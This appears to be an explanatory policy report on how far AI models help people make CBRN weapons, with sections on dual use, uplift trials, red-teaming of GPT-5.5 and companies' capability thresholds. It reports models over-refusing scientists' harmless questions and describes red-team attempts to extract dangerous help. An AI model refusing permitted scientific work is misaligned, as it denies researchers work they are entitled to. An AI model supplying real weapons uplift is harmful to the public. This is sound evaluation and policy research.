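# Assessing AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk without holding back beneficial AI

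## What has to be balanced, and why is it hard?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure through poison, infection, radiation or a nuclear explosion. International law bans two of the four kinds outright, biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The first has 184 member states and the second has 193, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

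Treaties bind governments, but a newer worry is that individuals and small groups could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most have lacked the skill, but the worry has grown with artificial intelligence (AI). A system that explains a laboratory procedure to a student, or proposes molecules for a new medicine, might give similar help to somebody who wants to hurt people. Policymakers want to prevent that without losing the medicines. A 2023 US executive order asked the Department of Homeland Security to examine how AI might help people make these weapons and how it might help counter them.

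Two kinds of AI system raise concern. General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many kinds of task, including writing code, summarising articles and answering questions about chemistry. Biological AI tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines these tools as models trained largely on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures rather than written language.

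Using a biological tool takes some expertise. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, and making little sense of the results. But the amount of expertise needed is falling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes AI agents (general-purpose models that carry out tasks in several steps) that can operate biological tools from instructions typed in ordinary sentences.

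Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with an AI system over what they achieve with other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook and can follow it, even if its output looks alarming, but it may give a good deal to someone who would have failed to find the right page. Researchers try to measure uplift with studies that compare people who have the AI system with people who do not.

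### The same work for good and for harm

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which wanted to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use the term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Others use it for anything that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The broader sense suits this subject better because it also covers harm by people outside the military, such as a lone poisoner.

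A live vaccine, such as the one against measles, contains a weakened form of the virus, so its manufacturer has to grow that virus in quantity and keep it viable. Someone who wanted to spread a disease would need much of the same skill, but would use it on an organism that had not been weakened. A question about growing viruses is therefore weak evidence of the person's intentions. Biological AI tools can also be used for both good and harm. Hanke and colleagues give the example that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at attaching to its host's cells.

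The best-known demonstration came from chemistry. Organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to talk about how others might misuse AI in its field. The company's researchers had never considered the matter. As an exercise, they had their drug-discovery software look for toxic molecules, and they published the results with two outside colleagues in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). Within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

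King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the announcement from Lentzos's university, called the molecules "highly toxic". That overstates the evidence, because the software had only predicted the new molecules' toxicity. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* is more careful, saying that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine, but not whether the new structures would be toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical warfare agents already exist. He has a point about amateurs, since a group that cannot make a known agent gains little from a list of 40,000 others.

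### From intent to attack

A list of molecules is only one of several kinds of help an attack needs. Someone has to want to carry out the attack, know how to do it, obtain the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt or reduces its scale.

As an invented example, suppose that a determined group has a 30% chance of getting through each of the four stages after intent, and that the chances are independent. Its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If an AI system raises the chance at the knowledge stage alone to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 2.4%, and even certain success at that stage would raise it only to 2.7%. If AI instead raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 13%. An assessment that looks at only one stage may therefore miss most of AI's effect, because modest help at every stage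 can increase the overall chance more than a lot of help at one.

Intent is the factor that AI least obviously affects. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, but attacks with biological weapons remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. People with the skill to carry out such attacks seldom have the motive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive.

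General-purpose models can clearly help with knowledge. They can explain and troubleshoot laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues report that they can supply some of the practical know-how usually learned at the bench. Biological tools help with design. Materials and production are harder for AI to help with, because a model can advise on a purchase or an experiment but cannot provide regulated substances or manual skill. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think these physical barriers still stop most novices. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, agrees that the barriers matter but describes them as weakening, partly because some suppliers do not check their customers.

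Delivery gets less attention than it should. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult had succeeded in making sarin, but it released the agent far less effectively than it had planned. The attack killed 14 people, but it might have killed hundreds or more. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side of such weapons is less well understood than design and production, which most AI evaluations test.

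### Why most of the policy concerns biology

The obstacles lie in different places for each of the four kinds of weapon. The table shows these obstacles alongside counts from *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed a database of 565 events involving non-state groups and individuals between 1990 and 2020.

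| Domain | Main obstacle for an attacker | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Precursor chemicals and production | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | Obtaining, growing and handling the agent | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | Access to radioactive sources | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | Access to weapons-usable uranium or plutonium | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The events include plots and threats as well as attacks, and the database records the agent people intended to use, regardless of what they obtained. The eighteen nuclear "events" therefore do not mean that anyone came close to a nuclear explosion. An event with several agents is counted in several rows.

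Nuclear weapons need material that only large industrial plants produce and that states guard, and better explanations of physics from AI do not change who has it. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are more plausible because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Tin and colleagues report that many experts want certain medical devices replaced for that reason. For both kinds of weapon, securing the material reduces the risk more than restricting information does.

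Chemical weapons caused nearly all of the deaths in the table. Dangerous industrial chemicals are widespread, and Tin and colleagues judge that simple chemical weapons require less education than the other kinds. They also warn that AI-designed molecules might fall outside the official lists of controlled chemicals. But because chemicals do not multiply, the quantity an attacker produces and delivers limits the harm.

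A biological agent can reproduce, and if it spreads from person to person, the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula common in national security work. Chemical weapons score high on threat because people keep trying to use them, while biological weapons dominate the worst cases because their potential consequences are greater. Hanke and colleagues explain that biological risk specialists accept that they cannot prevent every conceivable harm, so they concentrate on the kind that could cause a pandemic.

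No non-state attacker in the database has caused an event of that kind. Roughly half of the 123 biological events involved ricin or botulinum toxin, poisons that are produced by living things and do not spread between people. AI policy still focuses mostly on the kind of event missing from the record, and chemistry may be getting too little attention as a result. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI evaluations have covered chemical risks less than biological ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has taken up the subject, and a working group of its scientific advisers produced *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

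### What testing, delay and restriction cost

Complaints that safety measures hold back science often merge three different costs.

Testing a model requires money and expert time from its developer. Bengio and colleagues call comprehensive studies of AI's effect on weapons development rare and expensive, and Hanke and colleagues point out that academics, who build most biological AI tools, have few resources for evaluation. But a developer can test a model while engineers finish other work, or continue testing after release, so testing delays users such as cancer researchers only if someone decides that release must wait for the result.

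Delaying a model's release deprives everyone who would have used it, including the great majority with harmless purposes, and this loss grows until the day of release. Hanke and colleagues take the loss seriously even though they favour reviewing biological tools before anyone builds them. They argue that most such tools pose no substantial risk, so only a small fraction should have to go through review.

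Restricting what a model answers doesn't affect most people, since a historian or an accountant will rarely ask about viruses. But for as long as the restriction lasts, it burdens scientists whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, many of whom work on vaccines or treatments.

Safety measures can delay a model's release, cost its developer money, and lead the model to refuse scientists' questions. A person who says "safety testing will slow down cures" is objecting to delay. Replying that testing costs little may be correct, but it doesn't help a virologist whose questions the model refuses. These problems don't always occur together. In 2025, several large developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them anyway with stronger safeguards, such as refusals and filters that limit harmful use. The companies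 paid for the tests and some scientists had questions refused, but the public did not have to wait until the uncertainty was gone.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It is harder to test such a model without delaying its release, because the developer cannot recall it afterward. If testing reveals a danger after release, it is too late to prevent the model from spreading.

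### Two ways to get it wrong

A policy can err by restricting a harmless capability or by releasing a harmful one. The Belfer Center says that in the United States, overreaching rules could slow biomedical and AI innovation, while weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. The balance is hard because a government has to guard against both errors, and banning everything or permitting everything would prevent only one.

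Needless restriction leaves some evidence. Scientists complain, and developers can count refused questions and check how many were harmless, though treatments that were never discovered as a result are harder to count. A company can also loosen its filters the following month. A harmful release may produce no sign until an attack, so the developer may correct the mistake only after people have died.

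Past attacks are weak evidence of how likely that is. Tin and colleagues' database covers 31 years without a pandemic caused by a non-state attacker. If the chance of one had been 9% each year, independent of the other years, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 31 years. The record is therefore weak grounds for ruling out a risk of 9% a year, and it is also consistent with a risk of one in a million. Those two risks would justify very different policies. The record also ends in 2020, before today's kind of chatbot existed.

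Even the events that did happen are hard to count. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* covers 353 incidents over a longer period than Tin and colleagues' study, yet it reports 44 deaths from chemical terrorism, compared with their 965. The two studies must be counting different things, and a reader's idea of the danger would depend heavily on which one they read.

Evidence about AI itself has only begun to appear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of such potential misuse.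 A blocked attempt is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't show how far the person would have got. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent acting on its own has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained the materials or released a pathogen.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting is an especially poor plan here because the most conclusive data would be a successful attack. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, chiefly from experiments in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without an AI system.

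## How much does AI help people make such weapons?

AI models now answer written questions about laboratory virology better than the experts researchers have tested. But in the largest public trial to put beginners in a laboratory, those with AI finished the work no more often than those with only the internet. Much of the debate over AI and biological weapons is about how to reconcile these two results.

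Nobody can run a trial of a whole attack. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers rely instead on "snapshots" of where AI might help. They mainly put written questions to a model, have experts question it at length, give it tasks to carry out on a computer, or compare people who have AI with people who do not. Each method is more realistic than the one before it, but also slower and more expensive. As a result, there are many scores on written tests and very few laboratory trials.

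### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so the test measures skills that a vaccine researcher and an attacker would both need. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. The lists have four to ten statements, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of beginners that used this test among others. A random guesser would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000, so a score of 50% is a much better result here than on an ordinary quiz.

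Experts scored 21.1% on the questions that have no images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% on the full set. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because they cover different questions, and the Beam report also counts 279 questions in the whole test rather than 322. But SecureBio also found that the model outperformed all of its human test-takers. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of experts, a result that Bengio and colleagues treat as a sign of how far the technology has come, according to a summary of their report, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026).

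The comparison is a little unfair to the experts. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI or help from colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague or run the experiment again, so 21% underestimates what a working laboratory can do.

Most other written tests give similar results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models had overtaken people with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. But OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory protocols, on which experts scored 54%.

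Written tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer questions like these is unlikely to help anybody much. But a beginner may still get little from a model that can, because the experts who wrote the questions knew what had gone wrong and had the vocabulary to describe it, while somebody looking at a dish of dead cells for the first time does not.

### Expert questioning and computer tasks

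In expert red-teaming, specialists hold long conversations with a model, try to get dangerous help from it, and judge how good the help is. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 this way. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real but then unpublished study. A multiple-choice test would not have revealed this. The scientists also found that the model tended to discuss ideas but withhold practical detail. They thought this would make it less useful to a beginner, but that an experienced person might still benefit from its guidance on which problems to tackle and which biological tools to use.

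These are the opinions of three people who already knew the subject, and there was no comparison group. The model also refused so often in two of the three scientists' specialist fields that they could not assess its knowledge of those fields.

Computer-based agent tasks test whether a model can do a piece of work, not just describe it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of such tasks, including designing pieces of DNA and writing the code that controls a laboratory robot. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better on them than the median expert. *ABC-Bench* also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A model wrote the instructions, the robot joined pieces of DNA by a routine method, and the experiment worked in all three runs. A person had to run the code and show the model any error messages, which it usually needed to see only once. Three runs of one procedure are limited evidence, but they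 suggest that a robot could replace some of the manual skill that a beginner lacks, for anyone who can get hold of the robot.

Agents do less well when they have to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. They gave each agent everything the scientists had known at the time and asked it to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that the researchers had drawn from the laboratory's own decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the researchers work for Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners in this field. But the weakness matters for weapons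 because experiments often fail, and a person with no training would depend on the agent to choose what to try next.

### Trials on paper

None of these tests includes a person who needs help. Uplift trials do, and the cheapest kind asks for written answers or plans.

The first well-known trials found that AI helped very little. In 2024 RAND researchers had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, work on plans for a biological attack. One chatbot slightly raised the plans' scores and another slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 people who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and these gains weren't statistically significant either. RAND's participants used public chatbots, which often refused to answer, whereas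 OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions.

Sceptics took such results to mean that a chatbot was no more help than a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this overlooks how often people fail when they search for the parts of an answer themselves. The evidence in 2024 supported the sceptics, but it came from models that are now long out of date.

Trials with later models have found a larger benefit. Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4 found that it helped novices enough to contribute to the company's decision to release it under stricter safeguards, though trials of that kind had only eight to ten participants. In 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with 33 biologists at doctorate level. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan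 was fully workable, so a score of 0.64 can overstate the danger, because one critical mistake can make an otherwise good plan fail.

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed study using written and computer tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took written biology tests over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming, mostly did one long computer task each. Participants could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, people were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with AI outscored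 them on three.

The multiple sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentator's critique, puts the novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4, which differs from the published multiple, presumably because that multiple comes from a statistical model. Even with AI, the novices were wrong most of the time, but so were the experts on questions this hard, so the low scores are not very reassuring.

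A bigger problem is that ten people supplied most of the written answers. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found that some of the questions were online.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were not getting all they could from the models, and must sometimes have replaced a good answer with a worse one. Safeguards did not seem to be the cause, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

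### Trials in a laboratory

A good written plan does not guarantee a successful experiment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much AI helps with the laboratory work itself. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had ever worked in a biology laboratory, to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

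On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded. One person's luck could account for that final difference, and the totals are harder to interpret because the researchers helped anybody who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and do not claim statistical significance. Its observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could take video and audio, repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The version in the final study did not do this, but some participants said its long answers slowed the work down.

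Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

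The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally flag restricted requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

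The researchers decided before the trial that their main measure would be how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The work was much harder than any of them expected. So few people finished that the trial could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

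The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made a beginner about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving bad advice, and the high end that it more than doubled the chance. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless to beginners. It does make a tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely, though some of the more alarming claims about chatbots had implied an improvement of about that size. The researchers turned to this analysis only after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

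Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as fairly good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence for a small one, which seems right.

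Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less sure that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Where the beginners went wrong

Many people attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a chatbot can't give someone the steady hands needed to keep a sample sterile, even if it explains the procedure. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle, better models would not make much difference.

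The DNA task looked like a good example. Participants first had to choose which pieces of DNA to use, from a bank of 17, and how to join them, which took no manual skill. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made the correct DNA, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a different conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method. If 12 successes came from those 29 people, the success rate at the bench was about 41%, compared with the 21% implied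 by the original records.

The true figure for beginners in general may be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there even with the right pieces. Still, bad advice caused at least some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences during this task.

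The distinction matters for predicting the results of future trials, because AI companies can correct bad advice with a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues write that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that newer models also handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but confirming it would take another laboratory trial.

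### Why high scores and weak results can both be true

Bad advice explains only part of the gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory, because beginners also have trouble using good advice. An expert will often notice when a model gives a wrong answer and ask again, but a beginner may not notice, and may not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason their participants did not get the benefits from AI that scientists report.

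The beginners also used the models unevenly. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, an obvious step when a dish of cells looks wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, so using them more would probably not have been enough.

A test that marks each answer separately makes a long task look easier than it is, because completing the task requires getting every step right. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model's advice gives a beginner a 90% chance of getting each one right. The model would score 90% on a written test of those steps, but the beginner's chance of completing all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

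What was true of AI in mid-2025 may also no longer be true. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on language models with 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of the original findings, 44% no longer held and another 34% had become much weaker. Most of the expired findings described things models could not do. None of the experiments were about biology laboratories, but a finding that chatbots give beginners bad advice about DNA also describes something models could not do.

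Rising scores on virology tests are a poor guide to how much has changed. Hong and colleagues' participants had access to o3, which by mid-2025 had already outperformed 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. They still had little success in the laboratory, so an even higher score is weak evidence that people would have more. The improvements that Rodriguez and colleagues describe are better evidence, because they concern mistakes that demonstrably held people back.

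### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

All of these trials concern biology, and there is little public evidence about the other three kinds of weapon. The best-known demonstration in chemistry is still by Urbina and colleagues, whose software proposed toxic molecules. It tested what a specialised program could design, not whether a chatbot could help an amateur make anything. A chemical version of Hong and colleagues' trial would also be difficult to design. A harmless virus can stand in for a dangerous one, but much of the difficulty in making a nerve agent is surviving the process, and no safe substitute would reproduce that.

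No comparable public trials seem to exist for radiological and nuclear weapons. Testing what a model knows about the properties of nuclear weapons would require examiners who know classified answers, and publishing the scores might show outsiders which answers were correct. The gap is less worrying here than in chemistry, because access to the material, rather than knowledge, is the main obstacle.

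### Do the tests understate the risk or overstate it?

People who think the tests understate the risk point out that models have improved since the laboratory trials, and that a real attacker would have advantages the participants lacked. Hong and colleagues gave people 156 hours in total and made them work alone. An attacker could take a year, recruit friends and study in the evenings.

The participants in both laboratory trials were also beginners, and AI may help people more if they already have some knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the effect may depend on what the user already knows. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields might be able to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It also notes that a model can do more when developers connect it to tools and let it plan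 its own work. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial had chatbots but no robot like the one in *ABC-Bench*.

The trials also leave out delivery. Hailey Wingo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre told Transformer that AI help with planning where to release an agent could be a greater near-term danger than help with designing one.

The tests may instead make an attack look easier than it is. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory, supplied every material they needed and paid them to come. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. The trial also treated the tasks as separate exercises, so nobody had to carry one product through from beginning to end, and it simplified some of the tasks. Even under those conditions, about 94% of participants did not complete the three central tasks. As Guerra stresses,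 production is also only one stage of an attack.

The two sides disagree most directly about hands-on skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn to use a pipette or keep a sample sterile in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misusing biology needs only the basic skills, which many people have. As an example, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

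Jia and colleagues are right that inexperience is not a permanent barrier, and Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But almost no one in the trial managed to assemble DNA or produce a virus. Students in a competition also have teachers to ask, unlike an attacker working in secret. The trial suggests that inexperience is a bigger barrier than Jia and colleagues allow, at least over eight weeks and with the models of 2025.

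The most important gap in the evidence concerns people between beginner and expert, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses. Such a person would already have the basic skills and could recognise some of a model's mistakes. The paper trials hint that training helps people benefit from AI. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students did, though both gains might have been due to chance, and the biologists in Anthropic's trial gained a good deal. There are far fewer such people than complete beginners, but each of them needs less help. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and some partly trained participants would reveal more about the danger than another year of written tests.

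## When is the evidence strong enough to restrict a model?

Another laboratory trial would take months, and developers often release new models faster than that. At each release, someone has to decide from incomplete evidence whether the model needs restrictions. Developers usually make this decision using a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they require stronger safeguards.

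### From test scores to safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert questioning or laboratory studies.

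If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways somebody could use the model to do severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also describes the safeguards against each one and how well they work. The group then recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

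The group considers the scores, but they do not determine its decision. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people later find ways to make the model do more.

Much of the evidence comes from written questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the biological risk tests that developers had reported. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models now outscore virologists on such questions, so these tests can rarely rule out danger.

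### Where the companies set their thresholds

OpenAI has two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

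Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 2026, has two similar thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

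| Level | Who gains | What they could do | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic technical background | Create known threats | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or anyone with a model that works alone | Develop a dangerous new threat, or have the model do all the work | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
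| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep filters, vetted access, attack testing and security at least as strong as those of 2025 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-funded teams | Develop new weapons without a world-leading specialist | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower risk levels nearly match, but their upper levels have very different consequences. OpenAI commits to stop developing a Critical model, while Anthropic would release a CB-2 model with broader protections. Stopping development is safer in principle, but it also gives a company a strong reason to conclude that its model falls just below the threshold.

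Both companies compare new models with a baseline from a fixed date. For CB-2, that baseline is the best AI of 2023. If they compared each model only with the one before it, each release might add too little to cross a threshold, however large the total increase became.

OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and does multi-step research, as High in 2025. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, reports that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1, because its advice can save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic also treats the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model but has concluded it does not reach CB-2.

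These thresholds do not cover all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as an indicator of chemical risk. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. Anthropic's two thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

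### When a company cannot rule out the danger

In Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, people scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. But the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, so it released the model under its stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gives the same reason, and Anthropic later described the decision as precautionary.

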